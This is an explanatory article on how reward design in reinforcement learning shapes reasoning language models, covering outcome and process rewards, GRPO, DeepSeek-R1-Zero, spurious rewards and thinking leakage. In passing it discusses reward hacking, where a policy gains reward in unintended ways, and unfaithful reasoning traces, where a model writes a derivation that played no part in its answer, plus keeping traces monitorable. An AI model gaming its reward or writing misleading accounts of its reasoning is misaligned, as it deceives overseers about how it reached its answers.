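# How reward design for extended reasoning shapes the behaviour of language models

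## What does a reward score when a model reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or a second model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can base the reward on the final answer alone, on every line of the working, on the length of the working, or on the best of several attempts. Their choice affects how often the model is right, and it may also affect whether readers can trust the working as an account of how the model reached its answer.

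### From imitating text to earning a reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, the software draws one token, appends it and repeats. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters over a vast body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with worked solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school-level problems by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all training tokens. That loss counts the words of explanation in a human-written solution as much as the final number.

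A model trained to imitate example solutions also imitates their gaps. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that human solutions can be poor targets for reasoning, because people often leave out the reflection and checking that led them to the answer.

Reinforcement learning does without the example solution. The model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of the field) samples its own response to a question, a reward function scores the response, and the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in it. The base model is the model as it stood before this began. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts imitation and reinforcement into one formula. For a question $q$ and an output $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ move in the direction

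$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make token $o_t$ more likely, and the coefficient $c$ sets how far the update moves and whether it moves along the gradient or against it. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a data set and $c$ equals 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and $c$ depends on the reward. Mechanically, designing a reward means choosing $c$, and so choosing which tokens the update makes more or less likely and how strongly.

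### Three decisions behind one training run

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". The method involved no training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B wrote such steps and reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, the collection of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had released. The term now covers any text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer, also called "the reasoning" or "the trace". Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model can use a subtotal it has already written down.

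A developer can decide separately whether a model has room to write a chain of thought, which part of the output the reward scores, and whether the reward covers one attempt or several. Accounts of reasoning models tend not to distinguish these three decisions.

In direct-answer training a model must answer at once, while in reasoning training it writes a chain of thought first. These terms describe only the output format, and the same reward can be used for both. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, once with a chain of thought and once without, to isolate what the reasoning contributed. Format can affect accuracy substantially even without a reward. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the final answer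 instead of a full solution, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores individual reasoning steps for correctness or usefulness. Developers also score surface properties. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes format rewards, which enforce a fixed layout so that a program can find the answer reliably. It also describes length-based rewards, which constrain how long the chain of thought runs, either to cut redundant computation or to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for less computation. Developers often add both to an outcome reward.

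A reward usually scores one attempt, but it can also score several together. Evaluators measure pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard way to estimate pass@k. Either quantity can also serve as a training objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the pass@k reward as 1 if at least one of the $k$ responses agrees with the correct answer and 0 otherwise, on the grounds that people ask these models several times and look for a response that works.

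| Objective | Room for a chain of thought | What the reward depends on | Attempts behind one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer training | None | Final answer | One |
| Outcome reward | Usually, though not necessarily | Final answer | One |
| Process reward | Yes | Individual steps, often with the final answer | One |
| Length reward | Yes | Number of tokens, with the final answer | One |
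| pass@k reward | Usually | Final answers of the whole set | $k$ |

The rows can be combined. Direct-answer training is a setting of the second column and is compatible with a pass@k reward. A length reward is almost always added to an outcome reward, since a model rewarded only for brevity would soon write nothing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, instead classifies rewards by the architecture of the model that produces them, by granularity (process or outcome) and by semantics (whether the score stands for correctness, value or preference). These categories all describe what the reward measures and leave out how much room the model has to reason and how many attempts it gets.

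### The reward usually ignores the reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the score. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. The model writes its reasoning between a pair of tags and puts its final prediction in a box; a program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the answer key. Writing $a(o)$ for the extracted answer and $y$ for the correct one, the outcome reward is

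$$R(q,o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(o) = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and training maximises its average over the questions. For programming problems, test cases take the place of the answer key. The chain of thought does not appear in the formula at all. It influences the reward only through the answer that follows it.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for the accuracy of the final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. What the model wrote between the tags did not affect its score. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps, because they had found such models open to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward in a way the designers did not intend. Yu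 and colleagues describe scoring only the final answer as typical practice for reasoning models, and *Beyond Pipelines* attributes its popularity to low cost and high reliability.

The practice has exceptions, even within the DeepSeek project. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for the later DeepSeek-R1 Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward, calculated as the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. A separate safety reward covered the entire response, including the reasoning, but their helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, expressly to limit interference with the reasoning. R1's reward therefore depended on the language and harmlessness of the trace, but no part of it measured whether individual steps were correct. It is harder to tell what commercial systems do. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*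 (2024) announced the o1 model without disclosing what its reward measured, though the company wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to use the trace for monitoring. "Most reasoning models" therefore means most of those with a published recipe.

A reward computed from the answer also does not directly reward faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from soundness. A model that follows a bad argument and reports it accurately produces a faithful but unsound trace. If it instead picks an answer from some pattern in the question and then writes out a textbook derivation that played no part in that choice, the trace is sound but unfaithful. Both traces earn the same outcome reward if their answers match the key.

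### How a score on the answer reaches every token

A 0 or 1 at the end of a response has to become a coefficient for each of perhaps thousands of tokens. The commonest procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of the field. For each question the current model samples a group of $G$ responses, and each response $i$ receives its own reward $r_i$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the group:

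$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective, which *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, averages a score $J_i$ over the responses in the group and adds a brake:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{mean}(J_1,\dots,J_G)\big],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

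Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the response, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped, which means limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Once a token in a successful response has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, the clipped term applies, and raising the token's probability further no longer increases the objective. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, although *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many implementations set this penalty to zero.

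Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64 and samples five responses. Response A divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Response B crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which is an invalid step, and also gets 1/4. Response C correctly divides by 4 to reach 4/16, but then wrongly reduces that to 1/3. D and E make other mistakes and get wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$, so A and B each have an advantage of $(1-0.4)/0.49 \approx +1.22$, and C, D and E each have $(0-0.4)/0.49 \approx -0.82$.

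The formula for $A_i$ has no token index, so every token of B gets +1.22, including those that cross out the sixes, and every token of C gets −0.82, including those that divide correctly by 4. The update reinforces B's bogus cancellation as strongly as A's valid division, and discourages C's valid division because an error came after it. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, make the same complaint about outcome supervision in general. They worry most about penalising valid steps, since a model that loses reward whenever a promising idea goes wrong late on may stop trying such ideas.

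How much an outcome reward reinforces unsound reasoning depends on the problems. Crossing out a shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64 and 26/65 but fails for most other two-digit fractions, so over a varied training set the trick should receive more negative advantages than positive ones. In the long run, the outcome reward favours a step according to how often right answers follow it. That frequency is a decent measure of soundness when wrong methods seldom produce right answers, but a poor one when guessing often works. On a multiple-choice question with five options, for example, a random guess is right one time in five, whatever argument precedes it.

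If every response in a group has the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. Problems that the model always or never solves therefore drop out of training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one response in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and the others have about −0.26, compared with +0.94 and −0.06 without the division. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* avoids this weighting by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the 16/64 example to +0.6 and −0.4.

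GRPO rewards each response separately and uses the group only as a baseline for comparison, so ordinary GRPO optimises pass@1. Under a pass@k reward, a set of responses gets a single score. In the simplest version that Chen and colleagues tried, the trainer divides the sampled responses into sets of $k$, gives each set the highest reward found in it, and assigns the set's advantage to every response in the set. A wrong response therefore gets the same credit as a right one in the same set.

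### Giving different steps different credit

*InT* (2026) and the wider literature use the term "credit assignment" for working out how much each intermediate step contributed to the result. GRPO does not attempt this, for practical reasons, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can give different tokens different advantages because it trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the response. The value model is about the same size as the policy, and the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists the memory and computation it takes as a drawback. The supplement adds that the reward is inherently hard to predict for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. On the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO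 at a common default setting and came close to it after careful tuning.

Process rewards attack the problem from the other side, by collecting more scores. Divide a chain of thought into $K$ steps and let a judge, often another trained model, give step $j$ a reward $r_j$. In its plainest form the process reward of the response is the sum

$$R_{\text{process}}(q,o) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j .$$

The advantage of an individual token requires a further choice. *DeepSeekMath* standardises the step rewards over all steps of all responses in the group, which gives values $\tilde r_j$, and sets the advantage of a token to the sum of $\tilde r_j$ over the steps that end at or after it. Each token thus answers for its own step and for everything later. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps the outcome advantage and adds only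 the step's own standardised score, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\tilde r_{i,t}.$$

The fraction example shows how much hangs on this choice. Let each of the five responses have two steps, and let the judge give 1 to a sound step and 0 to an unsound one. A has two sound steps and each of the others has one unsound step, so six steps in ten are sound; after standardisation a sound step is worth +0.82 and an unsound one −1.22. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens in four of the steps have these advantages:

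| Step | Outcome reward only | Step rewards, summed over later steps | Outcome plus the step's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divides by 16 (sound) | +1.22 | +1.63 | +2.04 |
| B crosses out the sixes (unsound) | +1.22 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| C divides by 4 (sound) | −0.82 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| C reduces 4/16 to 1/3 (unsound) | −0.82 | −1.22 | −2.04 |

Both process formulas remove the credit for the bogus cancellation, but on these numbers neither rewards C's good first step. Summing over later steps penalizes it for the slip that follows, and adding the outcome term penalizes it for the wrong answer. Some methods target cases like C. *Cliff* (2026) uses a teacher model to find the first mistaken step in an incorrect response, gives a higher advantage to the tokens before it, and leaves the negative outcome advantage on the tokens from the mistake onwards. *InT* also concentrates on incorrect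 responses. This focus helps C but misses B's crossed-out sixes, because B's answer is correct. All of these approaches assume that the judge can tell a sound step from an unsound one. Whether real judges do this well enough for step rewards to beat answer rewards is an empirical question.

### How answer-based rewards took over

Training on final answers alone predates the models now known for it. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its answer was correct, and trained a separate verifier to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 candidates and the system returned the top one. They noted that some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and were therefore mislabelled. Their verifier chose among solutions but did not change the model that wrote them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022),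 in *STaR*, used correct answers to train the model itself. The model wrote rationales for many questions, and the trainers kept those that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. For questions the model had failed, they supplied the answer as a hint and had it write a rationale leading to that answer. They showed that, without the hinted rationales, the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward, since discarding a wrong attempt gives it a coefficient of zero. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought, and outsiders tried to guess the method. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, reported analyses suggesting that models of this type probably combined tree search with process-based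 supervision. DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025, showed that neither was necessary. Guo and colleagues applied GRPO with answer and format rewards directly to a base model, without prior supervised fine-tuning, and its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens although the reward had no length term.

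## Why does rewarding only the final answer lead models to reason at length?

The lengthening of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses has a partly statistical explanation: a reward on the answer also changes which traces the model writes.

### An outcome reward favours traces that tend to end well

A model that reasons before it answers first samples a trace $z$, with probability $\pi_\theta(z\mid q)$, and then an answer. Many traces can lead to the correct answer $y$, so the chance of being right is a sum over all of them:

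$$P=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid q)\,V(z),\qquad V(z)=\pi_\theta(y\mid q,z).$$

$V(z)$ is the chance that the model answers correctly once it has written $z$. With a 0-or-1 outcome reward, $P$ is also the average reward on the question. Its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta P=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(V(z)-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid q)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla_\theta V(z)\big].$$

Subtracting $P$ in the first term changes nothing on average, because the probabilities of all traces add up to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. The second term improves the answer the model draws from a trace it has already written. The first term makes a trace more likely if it leads to the right answer more often than the model's average, and less likely if less often. GRPO's reward minus the group mean is a noisy estimate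 of $V(z)-P$.

The formula does not include length. Suppose a model writes a short trace on 90% of its attempts and is right on 20% of those. On the other 10% it writes a longer trace that includes a check, and is right on 60% of those. Then $P = 0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.6=0.24$, and the coefficient $V(z)-P$ is −0.04 for the short traces and +0.36 for the long ones. Training therefore makes the long traces more likely, and if they made up half of all attempts, accuracy would be 40%. If the two success rates were swapped, the same reward would shorten the responses.

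### Why longer traces can succeed more often

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing the next token, however hard the question is. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in another pass through all its layers.

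Two theoretical papers compare what transformers can compute with and without written intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems within a class of highly parallel computations. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) proved a similar gap for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Both results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting.

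Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, measured how much a correct reasoning trace helps existing models. They asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or with the correct running subtotals already in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the subtotals and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Because the subtotals left only the last addition to do, the test does not measure whether the models would write such a trace themselves.

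### What happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. Their prompt required the model to reason before answering but left the content and length of that reasoning open. Over 10,400 training steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised accuracy to 86.7%. According to their supplement, accuracy on the three easiest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels soon settled at 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

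Response length rose steadily for the first 8,200 steps, while responses were limited to 32,768 tokens. The team then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy rose sharply. A response that hits the limit before giving its answer earns no accuracy reward, so the limit is in practice part of the reward, and the old one had presumably been penalising long attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

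The wording of the traces also changed. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses would contain more of these words even at a constant rate, so the count alone does not show that the model checked its work more often per line. It also does not show whether training created this behaviour or the base model already had it.

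### When reward alone produces thinking

Training can only favour traces that the model sometimes writes. Hanna and Corrado derive a broader version of this condition. Their agent can take ordinary actions, which affect its environment and may earn reward, and thought actions, which change only an internal thought state $\tau$. For a language model, the thought actions are the tokens that the answer checker ignores, and the thought state is the trace so far. Each thought action delays any later reward, and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes delayed reward worth less.

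Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ in thought state $\tau$ if it carries on with its current policy. Policy iteration, a textbook procedure that repeatedly switches to the action with the best expected return, replaces an ordinary action with a thought leading to $\tau'$ only if

$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau).$$

Rewarding only the final answer encourages a model to think if its current policy already does better after the thought than before it, by enough to outweigh the delay. Whether the model learns to think therefore depends on its initial policy. The addition test suggests that language models meet this condition, since their accuracy rises once the right intermediate text is in place.

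Hanna and Corrado also built an example without language. They pre-trained a small transformer to move around a five-by-five grid, where the symbol A preceded trips to the lower right corner and B preceded trips to the upper left. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The pre-trained agent learned this much faster when it could emit the symbols, and agents without pre-training never learned it. After training, the agent with the symbols emitted A, walked to the lower right corner, emitted B and walked to the upper left.

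In this model, an optimal policy never thinks, because thinking earns no reward and delays later rewards, which are discounted. In the paper's simplest example, the agent stops thinking after ten rounds of improvement, because it can store the best action for every situation. This result does not carry over to language models trained with GRPO, where neither reason for giving up thinking applies in the same way. A transformer of fixed depth cannot compute every answer in a single pass, and the GRPO objective has no discount.

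### Training draws on habits the base model already has

If the starting policy matters this much, two base models should respond differently to the same reward. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

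Before training, Qwen already showed four habits more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. After this, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, Llama scored roughly 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

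When Llama started with all four habits, the reward strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Countdown is a search puzzle that suits trial and error, so other tasks may favour other habits. Still, because the experiment changes the starting habits directly, it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of two models that differ in many ways.

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, also had such habits before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions, it produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including "Aha" and "wait". They found more in R1-Zero, though responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The habits probably came from the pre-training text, which Guo and colleagues report in their supplement contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's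 models.

The choice of prompt can also make training look more effective than it was. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 7.9% with the prompt used for R1-Zero. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the model to around 40% with either prompt, a gain of about 7 points from the higher score and 32 from the lower one.

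### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected the true answers. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

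Under random rewards every trace has the same expected reward, so the formula for $\nabla_\theta P$ predicts no systematic change. Any such change must come from the algorithm, and GRPO's clipping can cause one. With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping discards updates that would raise a token's probability further once it is above 1.2 times its original value, and updates that would lower it further once it is below 0.8 times. A token that began with a probability of 0.9 can fall below the lower limit but can never reach the upper one, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore discards only updates that would make this token less likely, so random rewards make it more likely on balance.

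A summary of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already strongly prefers. One such preference in Qwen2.5-Math is writing solutions in the style of Python code without running any, which is associated with higher accuracy in these models. The Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that about 65% of solutions took this form before training on spurious rewards and over 90% did afterwards. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

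Others suspect that the models had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to contamination, meaning benchmark questions in the pre-training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that its training data do not overlap with the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test questions. On either account, the improvement came from something already in the model. Researchers separately dispute whether a correct reward can take a model beyond what its base model could reach in many attempts.

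### Thinking leakage

The most detailed study of such reuse is *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3, a family of hybrid models. In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes a long chain of thought in a marked block before it answers. In no-thinking mode, the prompt template inserts an empty, closed block, and the model goes straight to its response. The model can still write out working in that response, so this is not strictly direct-answer training. Before the new training, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's responses in this mode already averaged 2,700 tokens.

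Zhu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train models of three sizes in no-thinking mode, then tested them on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Before this training, the same model scored 0.74 in thinking mode, so training closed a little under half of the gap between its two modes.

| Measure | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after (tokens) | 2.7k → 7.2k | 3.0k → 6.3k | 2.5k → 4.7k |
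| Reflection words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate after training | 94% | 86% | 84% |
| Activation shift after training | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Original accuracy in thinking mode | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

A response counts as thinking-like if the original model assigns its tokens a higher probability after a thinking prompt than after a no-thinking prompt. The think win rate is the chance that a response from the trained model scores higher on this measure than one of the original no-thinking responses, so 50% means no change. The activation shift measures how far training has moved the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally, along the direction that separates the two modes. It is 0 if they have not moved along that direction and 1 if they have moved by the full difference between the modes.

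These measures show only resemblance, and training could have taught new behaviour that looks like thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the 8B model, first by multiplying the weight change from training by a constant, without further training. Accuracy rose to 0.72 when they tripled the change, and no multiple they tried exceeded 0.74. The enlarged changes also made the model write the marker that closes a thinking block, which the original model never produced in 1,260 no-thinking responses. At triple strength, the marker appeared in 51% of responses. Across all the enlarged changes, it typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. Nothing in the reward required this marker, so its appearance is hard to explain unless part of thinking mode had returned. The accuracy peak is weaker evidence, because the team chose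 the multiples on the same 90 problems.

In the second intervention, Zhu and colleagues exchanged activations between the two models. Using only the original model, they identified eight directions at each layer that best separate thinking from no-thinking mode. While the trained model generated its responses, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain over the original model's 0.189. The reverse exchange raised the original model's accuracy to 0.300, which reproduced half of the gain. Replacing the trained model's activations along eight directions in which activations vary widely in general removed 22% of the gain, and replacing them along eight random directions removed none.

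A third experiment found that the original model stays in no-thinking mode largely because a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, attend to the empty block. Preventing this in the 5% of heads that attend to the block most moved the 8B model most of the way to thinking mode, while doing the same in random heads had almost no effect. Replacing one such head's output with the same head's output in the trained model reproduced 44% of the activation shift.

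The exchange of activations shows that most of the gain depends on the internal difference between the two modes, but training may still have taught the model something new. Removing those activations also shortened responses from 7.0k to 4.2k tokens, which could lower accuracy whether the model had recovered its long reasoning or learned it afresh. The reverse exchange is better evidence that training reused an existing ability, because the original model could use the imported activations with its own weights.

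Another of the study's results suggests that training did more than change the model's mode. When the team pushed the original model's activations towards thinking mode until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model, it scored only 0.29. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each accuracy in the exchange experiment rests on 180 responses, which gives a standard error of three to four percentage points even if the responses are all independent. And Qwen3 had a fully trained thinking mode to draw on, unlike a base model such as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

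Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions. Correct responses were slightly more thinking-like than incorrect ones to the same question, by about three percentile points on average. A single GRPO update computed from these responses moved the model's activations towards thinking mode, but the same update with the advantages shuffled within each group did not. This matches the sum over traces, since thinking-like traces ended correctly a little more often. Thousands of updates can compound this small difference.

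### How much of the length is an artefact of GRPO?

Long responses may also be an artifact of the GRPO objective, which divides each response's contribution by its length $|o_i|$ and so spreads the advantage over its tokens. For example, if a model gives two right and two wrong responses to a question, with one of each at 200 tokens and one of each at 800, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Each token in the wrong responses then contributes −0.005 at 200 tokens but only −0.00125 at 800, so the longer wrong response is penalized less per token. Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces each response's length with a constant. If that constant is 1,000, each token in either wrong response contributes −0.0005.

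| Response | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.00500 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 800 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00500 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the short wrong answer receives four times the penalty of a token in the long one. GRPO therefore favours longer responses among wrong answers and shorter ones among right answers. These pressures balance in this group, but they may not over a whole training run. If the model's state partly reflects whether an attempt is going well, the model can learn to stop early on promising attempts and continue with unpromising ones, and most attempts at hard questions are unpromising. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), training on only correct samples favours shorter responses, while training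 on only incorrect samples favours longer ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that outputs were longer when training used both correct and incorrect samples than when it used only correct ones.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses lengthened under both while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep lengthening after it levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter, at similar accuracy. The artefact therefore accounted for the growth after the reward levelled off, but not for the growth before. Liu and colleagues also found it in all five open-source implementations of PPO they inspected, which divided by response length although PPO's formula does not. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presented Dr. GRPO as a standard repair.

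It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero. The *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO divides by length, but the objective that Guo and colleagues printed in their 2025 paper does not, and their code may differ from the printed formula. The thinking-leakage runs are a clearer case, because Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens together. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does the same, every response's loss is divided by one shared token count, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The 8B model's responses still grew from 2.7k to 7.2k tokens, and division by length cannot explain that growth.

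## Does training to reason give better answers than training to answer directly?

To isolate what written reasoning adds, experimenters need to train one model twice, with the same data, algorithm and reward, and let it reason in only one of the runs. They also need to keep the model from reasoning in the other run, because Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained without a thinking block can drift back into long reasoning in its response. The comparisons closest to this design mostly use small models, and their results depend heavily on the task.

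### The same training with and without a chain of thought

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. The tasks included simplifying fractions, sorting words, manipulating matrices and solving small sudokus, and the team favoured those the model already got right some of the time. Every run used GRPO with an outcome reward on 20,000 examples. In the reasoning runs, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens before its answer. In the direct runs, the team prompted it to answer at once and placed the opening answer tag immediately after the question.

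They also wanted to know whether the reasoning runs produced reasoning that mattered, and defined two measures for this. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The experimenters cut the trace $z$ after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at that point, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer $a$ that it gave after the full trace of $T$ tokens. They then compare $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and average over all the cuts:

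$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big),\qquad p_k=\pi_\theta(a\mid q,z_{1:k}).$$

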